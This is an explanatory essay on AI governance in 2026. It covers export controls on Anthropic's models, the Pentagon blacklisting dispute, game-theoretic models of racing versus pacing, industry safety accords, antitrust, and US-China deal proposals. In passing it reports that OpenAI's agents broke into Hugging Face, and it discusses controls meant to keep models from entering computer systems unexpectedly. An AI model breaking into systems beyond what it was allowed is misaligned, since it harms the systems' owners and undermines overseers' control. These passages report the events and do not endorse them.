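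The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but Commerce was already backing down. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and by July 1 Fable 5 was returning worldwide. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 would go to US organisations, with access for foreign partners still to be worked out with the government.

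In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to the German broadcaster DW. The government won lasting commitments with a letter of doubtful legality because Anthropic obeyed it before a court could rule. But a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, in Rozenshtein's view, so the government also had a reason to settle.

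Allied countries lost access without warning. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for Europe to control its own AI. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked Washington to lift the restrictions, though the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the reactions of allied governments as mixed. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the allies were taking the order too personally. He wrote that US officials hadn't seriously considered the allies, who were collateral damage in a domestic dispute.

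### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the same government. The US defence department began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September 2025 the department insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to everything except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises the company's later court petition. The company argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted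 access.

Around the start of March 2026, just before war with Iran, the government went well beyond looking for another supplier and announced measures to punish Anthropic. Trump banned the company across the federal government, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. That label, which the government had traditionally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, bars contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

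Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

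On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

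Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

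Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier can be a security risk because it can refuse, even if it has never threatened to switch anything off. Anthropic argues that this would turn a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. Few companies would then want to keep any control over how the military uses their models.

The dispute has hurt both sides. Anthropic has kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. It says it has lost billions of dollars of business, though that didn't prevent its record share sale. The Pentagon evidently found Claude hard to do without at first. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By November 20 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was saying that the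 department no longer used Claude for war or supply chain work.

### What middle powers can bargain with

The Fable 5 shutdown strengthened the case for middle powers to depend less on American AI. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that economic incentives don't reliably restrain the current US administration, so no ally can count on American frontier AI. If the best systems also give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, states without them are at the owners' mercy, and any reasonable country would want its own, however high the cost. Leicht accepts that both premises are disputable but thinks the evidence for them is growing. Four months before the shutdown, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had advised middle powers to compete at using AI in their governments and economies.

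Leicht proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. No middle power could pay for this or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and keep a place open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, though he doubts they would reliably join.

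Washington could break up the group by offering one member large data centre investments and exemption from export controls. Ben faced the same temptation when Carla offered him 60 dollars to drop Ana. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, which is hard to justify to voters at home. He concedes that some readers will take his plan as proof that it could never work.

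The ECFR's "capability club" is a cheaper form of pooling. Its members would jointly research alternative ways of building AI, share computing power, and offer poorer countries a supplier other than the United States or China. In return for money and access to other members' machines, the EU would let them use its AI "gigafactories", a €20 billion plan for facilities holding up to 100,000 advanced chips. That budget is less than a tenth of Leicht's estimate. He dismisses EU programmes of this general kind as underfunded research that would produce results only after American superintelligence was in use. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, even a lavishly funded project would depend on foreign hardware and maintenance, and its models would lag behind the leaders'.

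In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj would rather have middle powers pool the bottlenecks they already control and use them to bargain for access to American models. The Netherlands could contribute its chip-making machines, Japan its specialised chemicals and South Korea its memory chips. If the bargaining worked, it would save the $500 billion, and if it failed, the members would still have the beginnings of an alliance.

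But the member that carries out the threat bears most of the loss. ASML would lose sales while every other member of the group gained access, so the Dutch would want compensation. The other side would also start looking for substitutes, as South Korea did in 2019. Countries that control no bottleneck have less to offer. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that these countries could make themselves useful by integrating their industries with American developers, who want financing, data and industrial partners.

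Middle powers could also threaten to buy AI from China, and to redirect their chip exports and diplomatic support there, unless Washington guaranteed them access to American AI. The threat is credible only if Chinese models are good enough and the country making it could manage without American protection. Japan and South Korea would find that very hard. A country that did switch would be exposed to pressure from Beijing instead.

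Chatham House describes siding with either superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access for a long time. It advises countries that take the bet to get access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them in writing, and to keep the option of leaving. A sudden cut-off would then at least breach a written guarantee, though the speed of the June order suggests that a guarantee might not prevent a cut-off.

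Middle powers could also make access to their markets conditional on safety tests. If the EU and Japan admitted only models that had passed, developers would have to let outside examiners study their systems before earning money there. But if a leading developer refused, governments would have to deny their own companies the best available model, including for defence against cyberattacks, and so impose something like the Fable 5 shutdown on themselves. The United States might also retaliate. The ECFR observes that it has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Most middle powers are also currently more interested in innovation than in regulation. Brookings suggests a gentler use of their buying power, which is to commit public contracts to one another's suppliers so that those companies have dependable customers.

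All these strategies require middle powers to have something that others still need. Forethought has published a plan for when they may no longer have it. Middle powers would preserve as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI is improving rapidly, and use it to ensure that superintelligence, once built, refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This plan faces a commitment problem, because the middle powers would have to check how another country's most secret system behaves, and its owner could retrain it later, when they could no longer object.

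## What holds alliances among rival developers together?

Rival AI companies can't easily inspect one another's most secret systems. Several say they want to develop AI more slowly, but a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they have worked out when rivals can still keep a promise to cooperate.

### When a promise to slow down holds

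Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch. Every three months, each chooses whether to race or to pace. Pacing means limiting how fast it develops its most capable AI. If both pace, each gets a payoff of R = 6, the reward for cooperating. If both race, each gets P = 2, the punishment. If only one races, it gets T = 10, the temptation, and the other gets nothing. The payoffs stand for everything the companies care about, safety as well as profit.

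If the companies play only once, both race, because racing brings 10 instead of 6 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of nothing if the rival races. Now suppose they expect to play indefinitely, and each promises to pace until the other races and then to race forever. The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company values a payoff next round compared with the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

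A company that keeps the promise gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

T − R is the immediate gain from cheating, and T − P is the drop in the cheater's payoff when the rival starts to retaliate. Here (T − R)/(T − P) is 4/8, so the promise can hold if δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 60, compared with 28 for cheating.

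The threat works only if Birch finds out that Alder has cheated. Until then, Alder collects 10 every round. If Birch took seven rounds to find out, cheating would be worth almost 62, more than cooperating, even to a company this patient.

Now suppose that cheating also has a probability q of winning the race for good. The winner gets 20 in every later round, and nobody can retaliate. If Birch notices the cheating at once, it is worth

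10 + 9 × [20q + 2(1 − q)] = 28 + 162q,

where 9 is today's value of receiving 1 in every later round. This exceeds 60 once q is above roughly 0.2. Greater patience barely helps, because a patient company also puts more value on a permanent victory. Even with δ close to 1, the promise fails if q is above about 0.22. And if victory were worth 100 per round instead of 20, a 4% chance of it would be enough to break the promise at δ = 0.9.

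The threat of future punishment therefore no longer deters a company that can win outright, because its rivals could not punish it afterwards. These payoffs are invented, and a company that expected to lose control of its own AI would value victory much less.

Nobody knows q for the real race. Amodei says that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so a company that pulls ahead doesn't usually stay ahead for long. But AI that helps develop its own successors could make a short lead last. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that advances in this kind of self-improvement had sped up work on Google's Gemini models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). If other developers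 are getting similar help, each has more reason to worry about a rival's head start.

### What the companies have promised

Some of the pressure to pace frontier development comes from AI company employees, who asked governments to do so in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter does not bind their employers, and employees who want to go further can do little except speak out or resign. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes two researchers, formerly at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who warned in September that the industry was putting everyone's lives at risk.

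Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, assess the letter's claims for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much automation will speed up AI progress or how dangerous it will be. They recommend that governments set danger thresholds now, and push companies away from the riskiest research only if AI crosses one. They also want faster work on ways for parties that distrust each other to verify an agreement. In the model, better verification would shorten the time before rivals notice a cheater.

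Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they were already discussing it when Amodei called for coordination in September. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August. He proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies intend to go ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are not among the founders.

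Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. It can fine brokers or bar them from the business because the law requires most of them to belong, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI company that disliked a ruling could leave a voluntary body, and the remaining members could do little except tell the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from September, has a wider membership. Its members are all American companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. CNA (2026) reports that they met members of the Trump administration's AI task force on December 3 and set deadlines. By December 31 they are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models, and to announce how they will make sure that models don't get into computer systems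 in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends for its fees on the company it checks. There is no penalty for missing any of the December milestones. The administration could hurt a company that broke its word, as it showed when it shut down Fable 5 with a single letter. But the strength of that threat depends on the president's interest in the subject, and Trump has called warnings about AI risks "hoaxes".

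Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Even if each of the six signatories independently had a 90% chance of keeping its promises, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would break them.

### Two proposals for limiting speed

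The accord's milestones and the standards body cover testing and internal controls, and a company could meet all their requirements while developing AI as fast as it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He wrote the essay in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and argued that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same sort of access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

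Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The promise about evaluators has since proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says they are holding back some access to protect their intellectual property. Any agreement among competitors faces this problem, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

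On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
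- The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks the testing rules and the thresholds together come close to a licence to train. A company that broke these rules could lose the model it had cheated to build, a far more serious penalty than embarrassment. An agency that can stop a training run also lowers q, because it can catch a cheater before the race is over if it notices in time. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

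OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

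OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gave each one a probability of one in five, its perplexity would be 5, which is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures, despite their value to competitors.

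But perplexity is a poor basis for a treaty between rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that it is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's numbers come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer close to a limit would also have a reason to understate its model's performance.

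OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, so the plan is still too vague for any company to breach. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the plan on X as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

### Slowing down alone

In the model, a company that slows down while its rival races gets the worst payoff. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have slowed down without a binding agreement, OpenAI with a pause in September. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers hold themselves to comparable standards.

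Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

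The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when pretraining really begins. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The newsletter accepts that the company probably moved something in the schedule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Securities law may therefore be a stronger check on this claim than any of the industry's safety agreements.

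A company might slow down alone because it would lose less by doing so than the model assumes. Anthropic kept releasing products while it postponed pretraining, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A company may also benefit from better security whatever its rivals do.

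Amodei offers another reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, good conduct helps companies recruit, so they have a reason to behave well even without threats of retaliation. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks that Anthropic's efforts to lead encourage others to race towards superintelligence.

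The reward would have to be large to hold back a company that saw a chance to win permanently. While Anthropic was postponing its next model, Google released four new versions of Gemini and used AI to speed up development. Google broke no promise, since neither the standards body nor the accord's milestones limited the pace of development. But when a rival speeds up, Anthropic has more to lose by extending its delay beyond January.

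### The charge that pacing is a cartel

Agreements among leading companies can also harm everyone they leave out. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He supports guardrails, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race when he proposed slowing it down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, which is why he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

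The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* extends the objection to laws. The magazine argues that only rich, established companies could easily afford the tests and evaluators Amodei wants, so new competitors would never get started. It also suspects that open models, which anyone can download, are the biggest long-term threat to incumbents. A rule allowing an agency to withdraw dangerous models would be especially hard on developers of open models, who can't recall downloaded copies.

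Anthropic's main answer is to exempt small companies. The rules it proposed in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey every safety rule. OpenAI says shared standards should accommodate different technical approaches, and that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

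These replies answer part of the charge. A start-up would be exempt, and a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first, giving followers time to catch up. But a young company would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival, and it would find the cost of compliance harder to bear than Google would. And if three leading companies write the tests, they may choose tests that suit their own way of building AI, even with good intentions.

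Competition law poses a more immediate difficulty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

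On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking an injunction and triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on the executives' own statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. They argue that anyone who asks for a waiver knows they may need one. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

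A sincere concern for safety might not protect the companies in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. Still, the consumers would have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and Altman and Musk's public support for pacing may fall well short of that. Whatever the outcome, the case gives the companies a perverse incentive to break any promise to slow down, because keeping it could expose them to triple damages that they might avoid by breaking it.

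Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A law would make a private agreement unnecessary and would bind companies that never wanted to cooperate. Through Congress, it would also give the public some influence that it lacks in a standards body run by three companies.

Some members of Congress want much more than Amodei has offered. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna compared AI executives to priests who keep everyone else ignorant by speaking Latin. He wants to ban self-improving AI and introduce criminal penalties. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

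Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks enough Republicans might support narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents to Congress.

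## Can rival states agree to share before anyone has won?

Congress can regulate Google and Anthropic, but not companies in Beijing or Shenzhen. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, the United States and China both have reason to fear losing the race. Agreeing now on what the winner will owe the loser could give each some protection, but the winner would have to keep the agreement after becoming strong enough to break it.

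### A guaranteed fifth

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will end up in power, a situation they call a veil of ignorance. The United States and China could each promise that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might sign, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

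A guaranteed fifth of the world's resources and a one-in-five chance of getting all of them deliver the same amount on average. The guarantee is worth more to a country only if the first slice of resources matters more to it than the last. Suppose a country values a share x at √x. The guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.20. This country would value a guaranteed 4% as much as the gamble, since √0.04 is also 0.20.

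More generally, a country with a probability p of winning will accept any guaranteed share above p². Two evenly matched rivals need only 25% each, which leaves half to bargain over. If one of them has a 90% chance of winning, it needs 81% and its rival needs 1%, so only 18% is left. A country that is sure of winning needs 100%, so it can't gain from a deal.

Overconfidence has the same effect. If each rival believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both.

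The square root is only an illustration, and most people are more cautious than it implies. Economists measure caution by an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the index is above 1 for most people and that US government guidelines assume 1.4. But a ruler who cares mainly about supremacy might value a share x of the world at x². A fifth of the world would then be worth 0.04 to him and the gamble would still be worth 0.20, so he would gamble.

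MacAskill and Moorhouse also make an argument that doesn't depend on caution. If cooperation gets the world safely through the intelligence explosion, total wealth could be so large that a modest share of it exceeds what a country could expect from racing. The argument works better for income than for control, which is harder to share.

### When a rival is getting stronger

The political scientist James Fearon examined promises of this kind in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and property, so two states should both prefer to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Suppose they dispute something worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and war would do damage worth a to A and b to B. A expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is at least as good as war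 for both. If p is 0.6 and a and b are both 0.1, that range is 0.5 to 0.7.

Fearon asked why rational states fight. They may misjudge one another, because each has reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its weaknesses. They may also be unable to promise credibly that they will keep an agreement, and this commitment problem is most severe when the balance of power is shifting.

Two hypothetical countries, Upland and Lowland, divide a resource worth 1 this year and 1 next year. Lowland would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but its AI programme will raise that to 0.9 by next year. The winner of a war takes the whole resource from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

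If Upland attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If Upland stays at peace, Lowland can offer it at most all of this year's resource, worth 1. Next year Upland would expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so Lowland will have no reason to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to Upland, so it attacks.

Lowland expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the war, so the two countries end up with 1.8 between them out of a possible 2. Both would prefer a deal that gave Upland 1.4 and Lowland the remaining 0.6. But Lowland would have to hand over at least 0.4 next year, when nobody could force it to. Upland is in the same position as Ana when Ben asked her to help pay for the trolley.

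Upland wouldn't attack if Lowland's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, because it could then count on 0.4 next year and peace could be worth up to 1.4. It also wouldn't attack if each side lost 0.5 by going to war, since fighting would then bring it only 0.9. Nuclear weapons make the losses from war far larger than that, which is a reason to doubt that the United States or China would invade the other over AI. Sabotage carries smaller losses, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that by default the two countries might sabotage each other as they compete for a larger share of the world's resources.

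The model also gives reason to doubt that a bigger American lead makes everyone safer. Amodei argues that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, because it gives them room to slow down. But to the Chinese government, a widening American lead looks like Lowland's AI programme. Chinese leaders might trust American intentions today and still worry about what a later president would do with a permanent advantage.

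A deal therefore has to remain enforceable after someone wins, or else prevent anyone from winning. Most detailed proposals aim for the second.

### A halt led by two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped everyone from building superintelligence until it could be done safely, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

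The coalition would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes, such as better training algorithms. It would offer other countries benefits for joining, including security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if it had to.

The plan rests on the belief that developers aren't on course to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would delay others from catching up by perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

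An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the decisions. It could admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but only a few parties would have a say in changing the rules, so that the council could act quickly. Everyone else would gain protection from a disaster and keep the use of existing AI. While the halt lasted, there would be no gains from superintelligence to divide. When it ended, the United States and China would be in the best position to set the terms.

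### A pause out of self-interest

A treaty might be easier to reach if each country wanted to pause anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, which falls on both states no matter which one caused it.

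The outcome depends on C, the gap between the two states' capabilities, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain everyone is about what it would take to build superintelligence. If C is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If C is low, both race, especially when they are nearly equal in capability. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The leader might also pause while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to win.

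A simplified version shows why sharing matters. Suppose the states are equally capable, a state that races always beats one that pauses, and the risk of losing control is 15% whether one or both race. If winning is worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and losing control is worth −C, a state expects 0.5 when both pause and 0.85 − 0.15C when it races alone. It will keep to a mutual pause only if C is above about 2.3, so losing control must be more than twice as bad as winning is good.

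If the loser instead gets 30% of what the winner gets, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and C need only exceed about 1.3. At 70%, the pause is worth 0.85, and racing alone is never worth more than that, however small C is. So a believable promise to share could make a pause attractive even to a government that took little notice of the risks. But either state would still race if it expected the other to.

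Roussel and colleagues accept that conditions favourable to a moratorium currently look limited, but think concern about AI is making such conditions more common. They cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence is indirect, since the model depends on what governments believe. In the model, each state acts for itself, and no international body makes decisions. The gains go to states, and nothing determines how much a state passes on to its people.

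### Starting at home, or with a threat

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for international pacing by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, countries coordinate before they introduce serious rules at home. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the reverse order may be better in practice. They believe the US government could make its companies slow down today with little preparation, and then extend the arrangement abroad.

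They offer several ways to do it, including a temporary ban on improving the most capable models. Another option would make companies use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they had to publish. A company might also have to wait about nine months before using a new model for AI research. In the version they consider ideal, independent assessors would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe a company was creating, and the government might cap it at, for example, 1% per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11%.

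The American government and its auditors would make the decisions until other countries joined. The post is about reducing the risk of catastrophe and doesn't cover how to divide the gains, although the rule on outside customers would keep companies from reserving most of their computing power for themselves.

An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese developers learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail by 6 to 7 months, but would trail by 13 to 14 months if their developers couldn't learn from American ones. The estimate starts from leading US companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power, which past trends suggest should give them a 13-month lead. Chinese developers seem to make up about half of that by training on American models' answers. The evidence for these figures is sparse. A Chinese company could still catch up with a paused America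 in six months, as Scher and colleagues predict, but it might then have no more advanced models to copy.

The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead over China the US would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks anxiety about China is a greater obstacle to slowing down than any measured gap.

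In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. The obvious way to do this is to restrict the supply of chips, where Washington already has leverage. The threat only works if Washington also makes a believable promise to stop once China has agreed, because Chinese leaders gain nothing by signing if they expect the pressure to continue regardless.

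Under such a deal the two governments would decide together, but the United States would choose the timing and apply the pressure. China would gain a chance to catch up, or at least avoid a formal commitment to stay behind. Countries that were neither throttling nor being throttled would have no obvious way to influence the terms.

### A joint project among allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies build the most capable systems together. The plan includes AI equivalents of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. An international AI agency would check that countries regulate their developers properly, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. A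 partnership of allied governments and companies could then carry out the largest training runs at well-guarded sites.

His main assumption is that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. On the trends he describes, a single training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. Few companies or countries could pay for that alone, so they would have a reason to pool their resources. He acknowledges that cheaper training methods would considerably weaken the case for the scheme.

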